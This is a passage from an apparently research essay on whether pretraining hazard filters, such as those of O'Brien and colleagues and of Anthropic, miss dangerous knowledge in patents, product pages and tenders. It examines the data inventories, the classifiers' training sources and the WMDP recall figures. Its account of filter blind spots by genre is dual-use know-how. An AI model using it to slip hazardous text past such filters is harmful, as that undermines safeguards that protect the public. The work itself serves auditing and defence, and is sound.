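For datasets that were both useful and unique, RAND proposed a third test, weighing the security gained by restricting them against what the public would lose. People who live or work near a hazardous site, for example, need to know where it is. This test was the hardest to apply because nobody had thoroughly studied the value of public access.

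The percentages are based on analysts' judgment, and the sample could bias them in either direction. The team picked the datasets that looked most sensitive, so the share among all federal data was probably lower. But it searched after the first withdrawals, and some of the most sensitive material may already have been removed. RAND was careful not to conclude that federal information gave attackers no special benefit.

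The hurried withdrawals partly succeeded. Agencies had already restricted the few datasets that RAND judged both useful and unique. In the terms used for filters, their recall on this small group was good, but recall does not measure how much harmless information they also removed.

RAND's tests also apply to training data, with one important change. An agency deciding whether to withdraw a map cannot remove copies held by private companies, but a developer controls the whole corpus, so the test becomes whether the same information remains elsewhere in that corpus after filtering. If a research paper and a shop's page both give the right gap between the frames in a beehive, a reviewer who considers each document separately will find that neither is unique and keep both. But if a filter has already removed the paper, the shop's page may be the model's only source for the figure. It is therefore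 better to judge whether a fact is unique than whether a document is, and to do so only after the rest of the filtering is done.

### When harmless pieces combine

RAND's review left out the possibility that someone could create new, sensitive information by combining data from different sources. If that is common, clearing documents one at a time doesn't work, because the danger comes from the combination. A model that pieced together the beekeeper's sensor treatment from public documents would be an example. This concern is stronger for language models than it was for maps in 2004, because a person had to find the right documents and see how they fitted together, whereas a model may have learned from all of them during training.

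But the same argument would justify withholding almost anything, since every fact is part of some imaginable combination. Checking every combination is also impractical, because 1,000 documents contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Nestor similarly complains that official descriptions of threats to national security range from physical attacks to the food supply. If seemingly anything could be a threat, inventors learn almost nothing from a warning about threats.

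RAND said officials should consider such pieces "in the context of how they might be specifically used" and check whether other sources offer the same thing. This test puts the burden on the person who wants to withhold a document. It also gives different results in different cases, as a usable rule must. Suppose the sensor treatment takes five facts, with four in every textbook and the fifth only on one supplier's page. Removing that page from the corpus would leave the procedure incomplete, but removing one of the textbooks would achieve nothing. If all five facts were in every textbook, a developer would have to remove the whole subject or accept that the model could learn them.

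A drawback of this approach is that someone has to write down the dangerous combination to check for it, and that record would itself be worth protecting. The patent office's secret list has the same problem, since outsiders can't check its criteria. A developer could let a few trusted reviewers examine the record, which would allow some scrutiny, though less than making it public.

RAND's answer also doesn't help with combinations that nobody has thought of. Stricter document review would remove more harmless text and might still leave those combinations intact. A developer can question the trained model to see what it can put together, an option the agencies did not have in 2001.

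## Taking stock: how much training text is patents, product pages and official documents

The first of the three claims behind the blind-spot hypothesis, that the text is in the corpus, is the easiest to test because several teams have published their whole corpus. If a team assembled its corpus from named collections, the list of collections is already a rough inventory. For text from a web crawl, someone has to count its source websites or train a classifier to label every page.

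### Counting websites in C4

C4 comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot, taken in April 2019, and has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. Dodge and colleagues ranked its websites by number of tokens in 2021 and found two patent sites in the top ten, one of them Google's. US government sites also supplied a significant portion of the text. American military sites supplied about 34 million tokens, or 0.02 percent of the corpus.

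The team also counted the patents from Google's site by issuing office. There were about 90,700, or one in every 4,000 documents in C4, and 78 percent were American. About 9,600, just over a tenth, came from offices that require a language other than English, including those of Japan, China and South Korea. Google's site machine-translates such patents into English, so translation software produced much of their text in C4. Machine translations from these offices make up at most about a tenth of the patents, because some of the offices also accept a translation from the applicant. But that figure excludes the European Patent Office and the World Intellectual Property Organization, which take applications in several languages and supplied another 6,700 patents.

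Software converted many older patents from scans to text, leaving misspelled and missing words, and some of these patents were also translated. A classifier tested on clean English may do worse on them, which would be distribution shift within a single genre.

Ranking websites works for patents because a few large sites hold most of them, but product pages are spread across many shops and manufacturers. In a later corpus of 200 billion tokens, also from Common Crawl, Wettig and colleagues found about 18,500 websites with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. A hive maker's 40-page site would never appear in a ranking, even if sites like it together made up a tenth of the corpus.

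### Collections that include patents on purpose

C4 contains patents because a crawler happened to find them, but some newer collections include them deliberately, partly because of copyright. Rights holders have sued several developers for training on their work, and American copyright law does not protect what federal employees write as part of their jobs. Patents and government publications are therefore among the largest bodies of English text that developers can use without permission.

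*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under an open license. Three of the sources consist of official documents. One contains American patents and published patent applications. Another contains everything available as plain text from the Government Publishing Office, including transcripts of congressional hearings and the Federal Register, in which agencies announce their rules. The third contains only the documents that federal agencies themselves published on the website where they post proposed rules for comment. Documents that companies submit to regulators seem to be largely missing from the collection.

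The team filtered the collection, removed duplicates and decided how often to use each source in training. The table shows the result for the three official sources, with a large set of research papers for comparison.

| Source | Documents after filtering | Size before filtering | Size after filtering | Times used in training | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 17.0 million | 1,003 GB | 661 GB | 0.25 | 4.1% |
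| Government Publishing Office | 2.1 million | 75 GB | 36 GB | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| Proposed rules and related documents | 0.2 million | 6 GB | 5 GB | 6 | 0.8% |
| Research papers | 6.1 million | 188 GB | 183 GB | 6 | 27.4% |

Patents were 13 percent of the collection before filtering and 36 percent afterward, when they were its largest source. They fell to 4.1 percent of what the model read, because the team used only a quarter of the patent text and repeated most other sources several times. A statement that a corpus is "a third patents" therefore means little unless it specifies the stage. The last column, which shows the share of what the model read, is the one to use for questions about what a model learned. That 4.1 percent is still 41 billion tokens of patents in a training run of one trillion.

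By this estimate, the average patent is almost 10,000 tokens long. If the patents in C4 are about that long, Google's patent site supplied about half a percent of C4's tokens but only 0.025 percent of its documents. An inventory should count both documents and tokens, because document counts alone make patents look negligible, as token counts alone do for short product pages.

Kandpal and colleagues set the weights partly by experiment. They trained a separate small model on each source that was large enough, tested it on common sense and general knowledge, and gave more weight to sources whose models did well. They assumed that small sources were high quality and used each one six times, which is probably why the proposed rules outweigh the far larger output of the Government Publishing Office.

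The same team compared whole collections by training identical small models on each. KL3M, an earlier collection of almost entirely government documents, scored lowest of the seven. Its model averaged 36.2 percent across seven tests, compared with 43.7 percent for one trained on filtered web pages. A developer who picks sources by such scores has good reason to use official text sparingly. But the tests cover everyday situations and school subjects, so a low score doesn't show that a model learned little technical detail from the source.

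Filtering removed 16 percent of the patents but 34 percent of the patent text, so the discarded patents were on average more than twice as long as the rest. Some were probably duplicates, since a granted patent often repeats its published application. Others may have failed a test meant to catch bad scans by discarding any document whose words are too improbable in ordinary English. Patents with long tables, formulas or rare technical terms could also fail this test, so the filter may have removed some of the most technical patents by accident.

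Many data sheets, tenders and regulatory filings exist only as PDFs, which older web corpora mostly left out. The Olmo 3 mix contains about 800 billion tokens of text from PDFs, nearly 20 times as much as the patent text in the Common Pile's training mix. Commercial and official documents are probably a modest share of those PDFs, which come mainly from academic sources and were filtered against tables and numerals. A developer who crawled PDFs from all kinds of sites and kept the tables would get a very different mix.

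### How software labels a page by genre

Wettig and colleagues used a tool called WebOrganizer to sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. It can count genres that are scattered across millions of sites. The team first read existing web directories and drafted a definition of each category. They then used a large language model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, to sort sample pages, and revised the definitions after checking where its labels were wrong or seemed uncertain. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model had trouble distinguishing them. Each prompt contained the page's text and address, the 24 definitions in random order and five worked examples of difficult cases.

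Running a model of that size on a whole corpus would be extremely expensive, so the team trained a small model, with 140 million parameters, to imitate it. This method is called distillation. The small model learned first from a million pages labeled by a smaller version of Llama, and then from 80,000 labeled by the large one. The team then ran it on a corpus of 200 billion tokens that had undergone ordinary cleaning and deduplication.

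The small model assigned the same format as the large one on 91.8 percent of test pages, and on 80.5 percent in the worst category. These figures cover only pages on which the large model was at least 75 percent confident, about four-fifths of the total. They also measure only agreement, and both models could be wrong about the same page. Errors of this size hardly matter in a rough inventory, but matter more in an audit that reports recall separately for each genre.

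The near-independence of topic and format, with its score of about 0.10, rests on a measure called normalized mutual information:

NMI = 2 × I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F))

H(T) is the entropy of the topics, which measures how uncertain someone is about a page's topic before seeing the page. H(F) is the same measure for formats. I(T; F) is the mutual information, the amount by which learning a page's format reduces uncertainty about its topic.

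A score of 0.10 still leaves room for large differences between topics. For example, a corpus split equally between beekeeping and baking would score 0.10 if product pages made up 68 percent of the beekeeping pages and 32 percent of the baking pages, or half of all pages. The share of product pages in a whole corpus therefore may not hold in one field. In the 200-billion-token corpus, 11.5 percent of the text was product pages and 1.7 percent was on industrial topics, which include farming and manufacturing. If the two were independent, industrial product pages would make up 0.2 percent of the corpus, or about 390 million tokens. The true figure is probably higher, because industrial websites tend to sell products.

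On the same measure, the team's automatic clusters scored 0.46 against topic and only 0.13 against format, and increasing the number of clusters from 24 to 576 hardly changed the scores. A developer who explores a corpus by automatic clustering will probably find a cluster about beekeeping, for example, that mixes research papers with shop pages.

### No category for patents or tenders

A larger project might have filled the gap that WebOrganizer leaves for patents and tenders. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 24 trillion tokens from the company Essential AI. Each of its 23.6 billion documents has labels in twelve categories, which cover subject, type of document, difficulty and several aspects of quality. The team used the same method of distillation and labeled all the documents in about a week on 512 processors.

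Essential-Web has two lists of document types. One copies WebOrganizer's and so has the same gap. The team wrote the other, which comes closer to covering official documents, with one type for legal and regulatory text and another for government and political text. But the examples are contracts and terms of service for the first type, and proposed legislation and press releases for the second. Neither list has a type for patents or tenders. Product pages appear among the examples of two types, advertising and e-commerce, so counting them would mean combining both types, which would also include other advertising.

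The corpus is more useful for finding narrow subjects. Its subject labels follow a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey Decimal library system, with up to 1,000 subjects at the finest level, compared with WebOrganizer's 24 topics. An auditor can search for all e-commerce pages on a subject about as specific as algebra, but the finer labels are less reliable. Hojel and colleagues compared the model that supplied their training labels with two stronger models, using a score on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model scored 0.88 on the broadest subjects, 0.64 on the finest, and about 0.86 on document type.

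WebOrganizer could classify patents as academic writing, documentation or legal notices, and may put different patents in different categories. It could plausibly classify a tender as a legal notice, an organization's announcement or structured data.

Adding a category is not hard. Wettig and colleagues point out that their method also works for other classification schemes, including finer divisions of the existing categories. Patents should be easy to recognize because they have standard sections for the background, detailed description and claims. Tenders will be harder to recognize because every buyer has its own layout.

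Some genres are too rare to study well by sampling the whole corpus at random. An auditor who drew 100,000 random documents from C4 would expect about 25 from Google's patent site, and could easily get 15 or 35 by chance. That is enough to estimate how common patents are to within a factor of two, but far too few to learn what they contain or how a filter treats them. The auditor would do better to find the genre first, by website or layout, and then sample within it. The overall count then depends on how accurate the search is, so the auditor also needs to check a random sample of the remaining documents for patents the search missed.

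### What quality filters do to each genre

Wettig and colleagues measured each format's share before and after two quality filters, the educational one (FineWeb-Edu) and the one based mostly on chatbot conversations (DCLM-fasttext).

| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Content listings, including catalogs | 7.9% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
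| Structured data, including data sheets | 2.1% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Legal notices | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Technical documentation | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

Product pages, catalogs and legal notices make up a smaller share of the text after either filter, while technical documentation makes up a larger one. The share of structured data rises under one filter and falls slightly under the other. Quality filtering therefore roughly takes care of text from shops, but it may not take care of data sheets. The table doesn't show what happens to patents. Their share probably rose if the classifier put most of them under documentation, and probably fell if it put them under legal notices.

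These are shares of the selected text, and the filters selected only 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu kept 15 percent of the corpus overall but only about 5 percent of the product pages, or about 1.2 billion of 23 billion tokens. It kept about 40 percent of the technical documentation, so that genre lost most of its text even though its share more than doubled. In practice, a developer who needs more text for a training run has to accept text with lower scores, and so removes less.

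The filters also change the mix of topics, which can offset the change in genre. Under FineWeb-Edu, science and technology rose from 4.1 to 15.8 percent of the text. If the filter's effects on topic and format are independent, product pages on scientific subjects would rise from 0.47 to 0.65 percent of the text, even though product pages as a whole fell by almost two-thirds. That assumption may well be wrong, since the filter could remove pages that sell laboratory equipment at an especially high rate. Anyone with the labeled corpus could check by counting pages with both labels before and after filtering. That count would be much more useful to an auditor than the overall share of product pages.

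Which pages a filter keeps within a genre also matters. The team tried to reproduce each filter's benefits by matching its mix of topics and formats but choosing the pages at random. This recovered 84 percent of FineWeb-Edu's average improvement in test scores but only 35 percent of DCLM-fasttext's, so DCLM-fasttext's improvement seems to depend more on which individual pages it selects. A hive maker's page that explains why ventilation prevents damp probably scores better on either filter than one that lists only dimensions and prices. If so, filtering leaves fewer product pages, but they are more instructive than average.

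Some developers choose the mix themselves instead of leaving it to a filter. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would do best on two general tests. The predicted mix had 5.3 percent product pages, less than half of their original share. It raised tutorials from 3.6 to 20.3 percent and cut technical documentation to 0.1 percent, although both quality filters had nearly tripled documentation's share. The effect on a technical genre depends on which abilities the developer wants to improve, so readers can't tell from a general description such as "filtered for quality" whether the genre's share rose or fell.

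Hojel and colleagues kept product listings in Essential-Web but let users filter them out. In their example, a researcher who wants a chemistry corpus uses the labels to select the subject, leave out advertisements and product listings, and keep documents with a lot of reasoning. Two models could therefore be trained on very different amounts of commercial text, even if both used text from Essential-Web.

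### What toxicity filters look for

Toxicity filters have even less to do with technical content. C4's makers used a word list originally meant to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene phrases, and it could remove a medical page because of one word for a body part. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the documents the list had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

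Newer filters are less crude but screen for much the same things. Kandpal and colleagues used two classifiers trained on a public collection of toxic online comments. They applied these to sources such as web pages, court decisions and chat logs, but not to the patents, the Government Publishing Office's documents or the proposed rules. That was sensible, since patents contain few insults, but it means the three official sources were checked only for length, legibility, duplication and personal data before training, and these checks varied by source.

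Essential-Web's cleaning rules still count words from what appears to be C4's list. They allow up to ten such words in a document, where C4 allowed none, and they exempt pages that look like mathematics or code. The other rules reject documents with fewer than 50 words, too many repeated phrases, or no letters in more than 60 percent of their words.

Suppose the maker of the beekeeper's thermal camera had put its documents online, along with a patent on the sensor treatment. The advertisement, with a photograph, a price and one sentence of text, would fail the 50-word rule. The data sheet might fail because it is mostly numbers. The user manual would probably pass, and so would the patent, which is long, grammatical and free of obscenities. The rules would then have removed the two documents least useful to a competitor and kept the patent, which explains how to make the sensor. A wordier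 advertisement and a patent full of tables could reverse the result. Either way, the outcome depends on length, layout and vocabulary, and judging the patent by what it explains would require a hazard filter.

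## Checking the hazard filter: what text it was built and tested on

Two teams have described a hazard filter in enough detail for outsiders to see which genres of text it was built and tested on. O'Brien and colleagues built one for dual-use biology, and Chen and colleagues built one at Anthropic for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither team reports recall for catalogs, patents or any other commercial or official genre.

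### A keyword list drawn from papers

O'Brien and colleagues started with two sets of biomedical papers released with the WMDP test. One set has 24,453 papers containing the kind of dual-use knowledge that WMDP tests, and the other has 66,360 papers on general biology. A language model listed the scientific terms in 15,231 of the dual-use papers, then kept those that pointed to biological risk even without context. Finally, the team dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

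This procedure favors the vocabulary of scientific papers. The team told the model to focus on terms "rare or nonexistent outside of scientific literature". That is a sensible way to avoid flagging ordinary web pages, but it also steers the list away from words that sellers or procurement offices would use for the same things. The check for common terms compared papers only with other papers, so it could not measure how often a term appears in shop listings or tenders.

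Suppose a developer used the same procedure to keep knowledge of beekeeping out of a model. The papers would supply terms for bee diseases, larval development and wax chemistry, few of which appear on a hive maker's website. But the list would also include some names of hives and feeders, because methods sections list the equipment researchers used, often by brand. A shop page selling those hives would therefore match the list.

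O'Brien and colleagues' list contains names of this kind. Several of the 100 randomly sampled terms they published are laboratory kits or reagents that suppliers sell. The list is also very broad: 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training phase contained more than one listed term, the threshold for a match. The team printed a few randomly chosen documents that its filter removed even with a classifier as a second check, including an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short and a forum thread about protecting software from reverse engineering. A filter that removes those could well remove many product pages too.

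This is good evidence that a filter built from papers can flag commercial text, but it doesn't establish that the filter's recall on such text is high. A catalog with hundreds of items can easily contain several listed terms, but a page for one product has far fewer words and is less likely to. Most pages that sell a common reagent also contain no dual-use knowledge worth removing, so a filter could remove thousands of them and still miss the few supplier pages that should be removed.

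### What the classifier learned from

In the second stage, a classifier selects which of the documents matching the keyword list to remove. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 documents from three sources.

| Source of the training documents | Labeled dual-use | Labeled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Documents supplied with WMDP, nearly all papers | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewrites of such documents by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
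| Web pages that had matched the keyword list | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The team writes that its labeled data consisted almost entirely of scientific papers, and that the classifier might perform poorly on the many other forms in which the same knowledge could appear. As one remedy, the team used a language model to rewrite each dual-use paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, to expose the classifier to the same content in different forms.

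These three forms are closer to a paper than a catalog is. For the lectures and articles, the team told the model to keep all the technical terms, numbers and statistical findings. For the exams, it asked for questions on technical knowledge likely to be unique to the paper. The rewrites therefore changed the tone and layout much more than the vocabulary, and none resembles a price list, a table of specifications or a patent claim.

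The web pages were another remedy, and some may have been commercial. The team took about 75,000 pages from its training corpus and had a language model label them, telling it to label borderline cases as dual-use. Every page had already matched the keyword list, so the classifier got no examples of dual-use web pages that the list had missed. The model labeled only about 11 percent of the pages as dual-use, which suggests that most keyword matches on the web were false alarms.

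Product pages were probably scarce among these examples. The corpus, called DCLM, had already been through a quality filter, and in Wettig and colleagues' experiment, product pages made up only 2.8 percent of the text that DCLM's filter kept. If the same share held for the 6,485 web pages labeled dual-use, about 180 of the classifier's 67,517 dual-use examples would be product pages. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower, because product pages are short and may match the list unusually often or rarely. Papers and their rewrites make up 90 percent of the dual-use examples.

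The classifier reads up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so the team split longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored high enough. This should help with patents and long catalogs, because a single passage could be enough to remove the document. That matters because models can learn from short stretches of text inside longer documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports.

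The classifier's effect depends on how strict the developer makes the filter. For the main training phase, O'Brien and colleagues' two main filters removed every document that matched the keyword list, whatever its genre. They also trained a model with a much more lenient filter, which removed a document only if the classifier's confidence was fairly high. That filter removed 0.94 percent of the documents in the main phase, so it kept almost nine-tenths of those that had matched the list. If product pages were among the matches, their removal would have depended on a classifier trained mostly on papers.

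### What 98 percent recall covers

O'Brien and colleagues tested the keyword list alone on documents they had held back from the same three sources. On the WMDP documents and their rewrites, recall was 98.02 percent and precision was 58 percent. When the test also included web pages, recall was 98.21 percent and precision was 44 percent. Adding the classifier raises precision but can't raise recall, because the classifier only restores documents the list flagged.

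Recall was slightly higher in the second test because of how the team chose the web pages, so it doesn't show that the list works at least as well on web pages as on papers. The first test had 9,782 dual-use documents, of which the list caught about 9,588. The second added 1,027 dual-use web pages, all of which had matched the list before the team selected them, so the test couldn't include any web page that the list would have missed. If the list catches all 1,027, the total is 10,615 out of 10,809, or 98.21 percent, which is exactly the published figure.

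The first figure is more informative. Three-quarters of its dual-use documents were rewrites, so the list still worked on papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. But the model that rewrote them was instructed to keep most of the listed terms, so the result provides little evidence of how well the list works on genres that use different words for the same things.

The team did not measure how accurate its filters were on the real training corpus, because that would have meant labeling a very large number of documents. Instead, they counted the removed documents by source and read a small sample. Most of the removed documents came from a collection of academic papers or from the web. The team found this unsurprising, since papers dominated the filter's own training data and are a natural place to find hazardous technical knowledge. The version that O'Brien and colleagues published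 at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 gives the same account of how they built and tested the filter.

The team found many false alarms by reading the documents the filter removed. This method can't find what the filter missed, because those documents are still in the corpus. Glarou and Jaggi similarly note that, with their medical classifier, a high score for a document does not show that the selected documents cover the whole subject.

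### The benchmark and the filter share their papers

O'Brien and colleagues' main argument for high recall is indirect. If the filter had missed much of the dual-use text, a model trained on the remaining text should still do well on WMDP. They used about 1,270 biology questions to test models trained with and without filtering. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 percent.

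| Version of the test | No filter | Keyword list throughout | Keyword list, with the classifier added in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Without the questions that are easy to guess | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Answer options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

The team made the two harder versions because a model can answer many WMDP questions correctly without the relevant knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. For the second row, the team removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly when given only the answer options. For the third, the team gave the model only the question and checked which of the four answers it rated as most probable.

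With the options hidden, the filtered models scored at or near chance. This is strong evidence that the filter removed most of the text a model needs to answer these questions. It is also some evidence against the blind-spot hypothesis. If the same facts had been common in catalogs or patents that the filter missed, the models could have learned them there, and their scores should have fallen less.

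The evidence is weaker than it looks because the test and the filter share a source. In a summary, O'Brien and colleagues say that the WMDP questions came from the same body of papers as the dual-use set. The team used those papers to build its keyword list and train its classifier. A lower score therefore shows that the filter removes the kind of text it learned to recognize. WMDP's makers have not said which paper each question came from, so outsiders can't exclude the questions whose source papers helped build the filter.

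A filter for beekeeping knowledge could be trained on research papers and tested with an exam drawn entirely from the same papers. A model trained on the filtered corpus might fail the exam but still be able to explain how to assemble a hive and which frames fit it, because it learned this from manufacturers' manuals, which the exam doesn't cover. Its score could be the same whether the filter had removed every manual or none.

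The same difficulty affects the comparison between filters. When the team used the classifier to restore documents in both phases of training, the average of the two harder scores was 30.5 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the keyword list alone. The restored documents evidently taught the model little that WMDP measures. They may have been harmless, as the classifier had judged, or some may have contained dual-use knowledge that papers seldom discuss and WMDP does not test.

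Later research has drawn on the same papers. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tests a method that marks hazardous sentences with a special token instead of removing them. Its training data include 5,000 documents from WMDP's dual-use set and 2,000 practice questions that a language model wrote from that set. If several methods do well on WMDP after training on its source papers, their results are much weaker evidence of how well they work on other genres than if each team had used different sources.

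### Anthropic's artificial test documents

Chen and colleagues say they compared six methods of recognizing harmful text, but they list five, two of which have two versions.

| Method | How it identifies a harmful document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labeled harmful and harmless examples |
| Prompted classifier (two versions) | A large language model compares the document with written rules |
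| Holdout loss (two versions) | A model specialized in harmful text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does |
| FastText | A very cheap model scores words and pairs of words |
| Name matching | Software measures how densely the names on a list occur in the document |

These methods could behave quite differently on an unfamiliar genre. The prompted classifier uses written rules, which can describe hazardous content without mentioning any kind of document, so it should in principle work as well on a patent as on a paper. FastText depends much more on the words in its training examples. Name matching could work well on product pages, where names make up much of the text, if the list includes the names sellers use.

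The team had no labeled documents to test the methods on, so it had a language model write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A version of the same model without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The test documents were therefore all a chatbot's answers to exam questions, a narrower range of text than O'Brien and colleagues used and even less like a catalog.

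Chen and colleagues report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The beekeeping filter with 90 percent recall and 75 percent precision would have an F1 score of 0.82. The prompted classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. A score of 0.94 means that recall was at least 89 percent, but this applies only to the artificial documents. The team did not score name matching this way because name matching was designed to catch only some kinds of harm.

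The prompted classifier took too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. They also tried adding either the prompted classifier as a second step or name matching in parallel. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, and tested them on WMDP. Name matching brought no consistent improvement. When they added the prompted classifier, which had come first in the artificial test, the model's score on the hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling as intended.

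The authors tentatively blame distribution shift and also suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt and easier to learn from examples. Another possibility is that the prompted classifier reviewed only what the first classifier had flagged. It could then only put documents back, and a few mistakes would restore hazardous text. The slight rise could also be noise.

If distribution shift is the right explanation, such a filter may also miss commercial text. The difference between a chatbot's answers and ordinary training documents would have been enough to make the classifier that did best in the test perform worst in use. Supplier pages and tenders look even less like a chatbot's answers than most web pages do. But the experiment did not separate documents by genre, so it can't show which kinds the prompted classifier got wrong.

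The team chose to use only the fine-tuned classifier. Filtering with it lowered the WMDP score from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, and the team saw no significant loss on harmless tests. Some of the remaining margin over chance may come from hazardous documents, in any genre, that the filter missed, and some from knowledge of ordinary science or from tricks such as choosing the longest answer.

Like O'Brien and colleagues, the team used WMDP's questions both to produce the harmful test documents and to measure the finished models. The team read samples of what the classifier had flagged and judged that they matched the information it wanted to remove, which is evidence of precision but not of recall. The team refers readers to earlier work for the classifier's training examples, so its account doesn't show whether any of them were commercial or official.

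### How classifiers fare in other genres

A classifier can also flag too much when it is applied to an unfamiliar genre. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used a general safety classifier that rates training documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). It looks for many kinds of harm and is not a hazard filter in the sense used here. A much larger model re-rated 975 of the documents that had scored 5. It rated only 2.7 percent of them (about 26) as severe and 61 percent as benign.

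Safety data sheets were among the typical false alarms. They tell users how to handle a chemical product safely, and they are both commercial and official, since suppliers write them to comply with regulations. Their many warnings may have misled the classifier. The immediate problem for this genre was low precision, so a developer who used the classifier as a filter would lose a lot of safety advice. Minder and colleagues checked only documents that the classifier had rated 3 or higher, so they did not measure how many harmful documents it missed.

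Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much writing style affects three classifiers that are supposed to rate a page's educational value. All three scored the same content differently when its style changed, and the one tested by subject favored some subjects over others. The researchers traced part of the problem to the language model whose labels the classifiers had learned from, because human raters gave lower scores than it did to a sample chosen for its difficulty. O'Brien and colleagues' hazard classifier is the same general type of model and also learned partly from a language model's labels, though its task is different and style is arguably less relevant to hazard than to quality.

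The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes a 2009 experiment by Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues that compared a change of topic with a change of genre. Software that had learned to identify authors from texts on five topics named the right author of 94 percent of texts on a sixth topic. When it had learned from five genres, it was right for 82 percent of texts in a sixth genre, so its error rate was three times as high. A change of genre could affect a hazard filter less, because authorship software relies on habits of style that vary with genre, while a hazard filter can also use the subject's vocabulary.

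Good results on familiar text do little to predict such a drop. *AraGenre 2026* (2026) reports on a contest to build software that recognizes genres of Arabic text. Thirteen teams averaged 0.93 out of 1 on the development examples but 0.53 on the final test, which the organizers had deliberately made different by including unseen genres and messier text. The software also recognized broad families of genre about twice as well as specific genres. An auditor who wants to report recall separately for patents and tenders should therefore check the genre labels by hand.

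*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) found a similar problem in software that detects fake news. When tested on topics absent from its training data, the software still ranked fake articles above real ones very well, scoring 0.99 out of 1. But at the cutoff it used, about 30 percent of the articles it labeled fake were real. The paper advises researchers not to rely on tests with familiar data to detect a shift in the data. A hazard filter's recall on product pages therefore has to be measured at the cutoff the developer uses.

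These studies make it plausible that hazard filters do worse on commercial and official text, but none tested a hazard filter on it. The size of any drop probably depends on how much vocabulary a genre shares with papers. A patent on a ventilated hive may share many terms with a paper on ventilation, while a tender for 200 hives may share almost none. A filter could therefore do much better on patents than on tenders, even if it was trained on neither.

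### What developers disclose

Companies have said much less about their own filters than either research team said about its experiments. Their general statements don't show which genres a filter covers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies keep quiet for competitive reasons and because details about training data could expose them to copyright lawsuits.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a standard report card for training datasets, which would show how a sample of the data scores on a safety classifier and how often different categories of harmful content occur per million tokens. This would be better than a general statement, but it would not help much with genre, because neither measure separates catalogs from papers. The classifier behind the proposal is the one that Minder and colleagues checked, so a report card based on it could greatly overstate the amount of severe content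 and would not show what the classifier had missed.

To judge whether a filter covers product pages, readers need to know how many product pages were in its training examples and its recall on a separate sample of product pages. Publishing those numbers would reveal nothing hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their filtered documents and blacked out the criteria in their prompts, but they published how many training examples came from each source. Readers can calculate from those counts that nine-tenths of the dual-use examples were papers or rewrites of papers.

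## Measuring what a filter misses in each genre

Suppose a developer builds a filter to keep knowledge of beekeeping out of a model, and the corpus contains 10,000 documents that the filter should remove. Most are research papers, and the rest are catalog pages.

| Genre | Documents to remove | Removed | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 9,500 | 9,310 | 190 | 98% |
| Catalog pages | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
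| Both together | 10,000 | 9,610 | 390 | 96.1% |

The developer could truthfully report recall of 96.1 percent, although the filter missed two in five of the relevant catalog pages. Catalog pages are 5 percent of the relevant documents but just over half of the misses. If the filter had missed all 500 relevant catalog pages, overall recall would still be 93.1 percent.

These numbers are invented. There doesn't seem to be a public audit that reports a hazard filter's recall by genre, although a developer could have done one without publishing it. The methods already exist in other fields. Lawyers who search a company's files for a court case may have to show that they found nearly everything relevant, and social media platforms need to know how much prohibited content their software overlooks. Adapted to a training corpus, an audit has five steps:

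1. Write down what the filter is supposed to remove, and stop changing the filter.
2. Divide the corpus by genre.
3. In each genre, draw one sample from the documents the filter removed and another from those it kept.
4. Have qualified people label both samples without knowing which is which.
5. Estimate recall for each genre, with a range that shows how uncertain the estimate is.

### Fixing the rule and the filter

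Labelers need a written rule before they see any documents. For beekeeping, the rule might be that a document counts if it would help a novice build a working hive or keep a colony alive. This rule uses export law's distinction between describing a product and enabling someone to make or use it. A catalog page with a photograph and a price wouldn't count, but one with assembly notes that explain the gap between frames would.

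Any such rule leaves borderline cases. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and say they did not confront it, because they used the score on WMDP as their target. An auditor, however, has to decide about each document. The auditor can consider later whether the same information is available elsewhere, as RAND asks, because that affects how much a miss matters but not whether the filter missed something.

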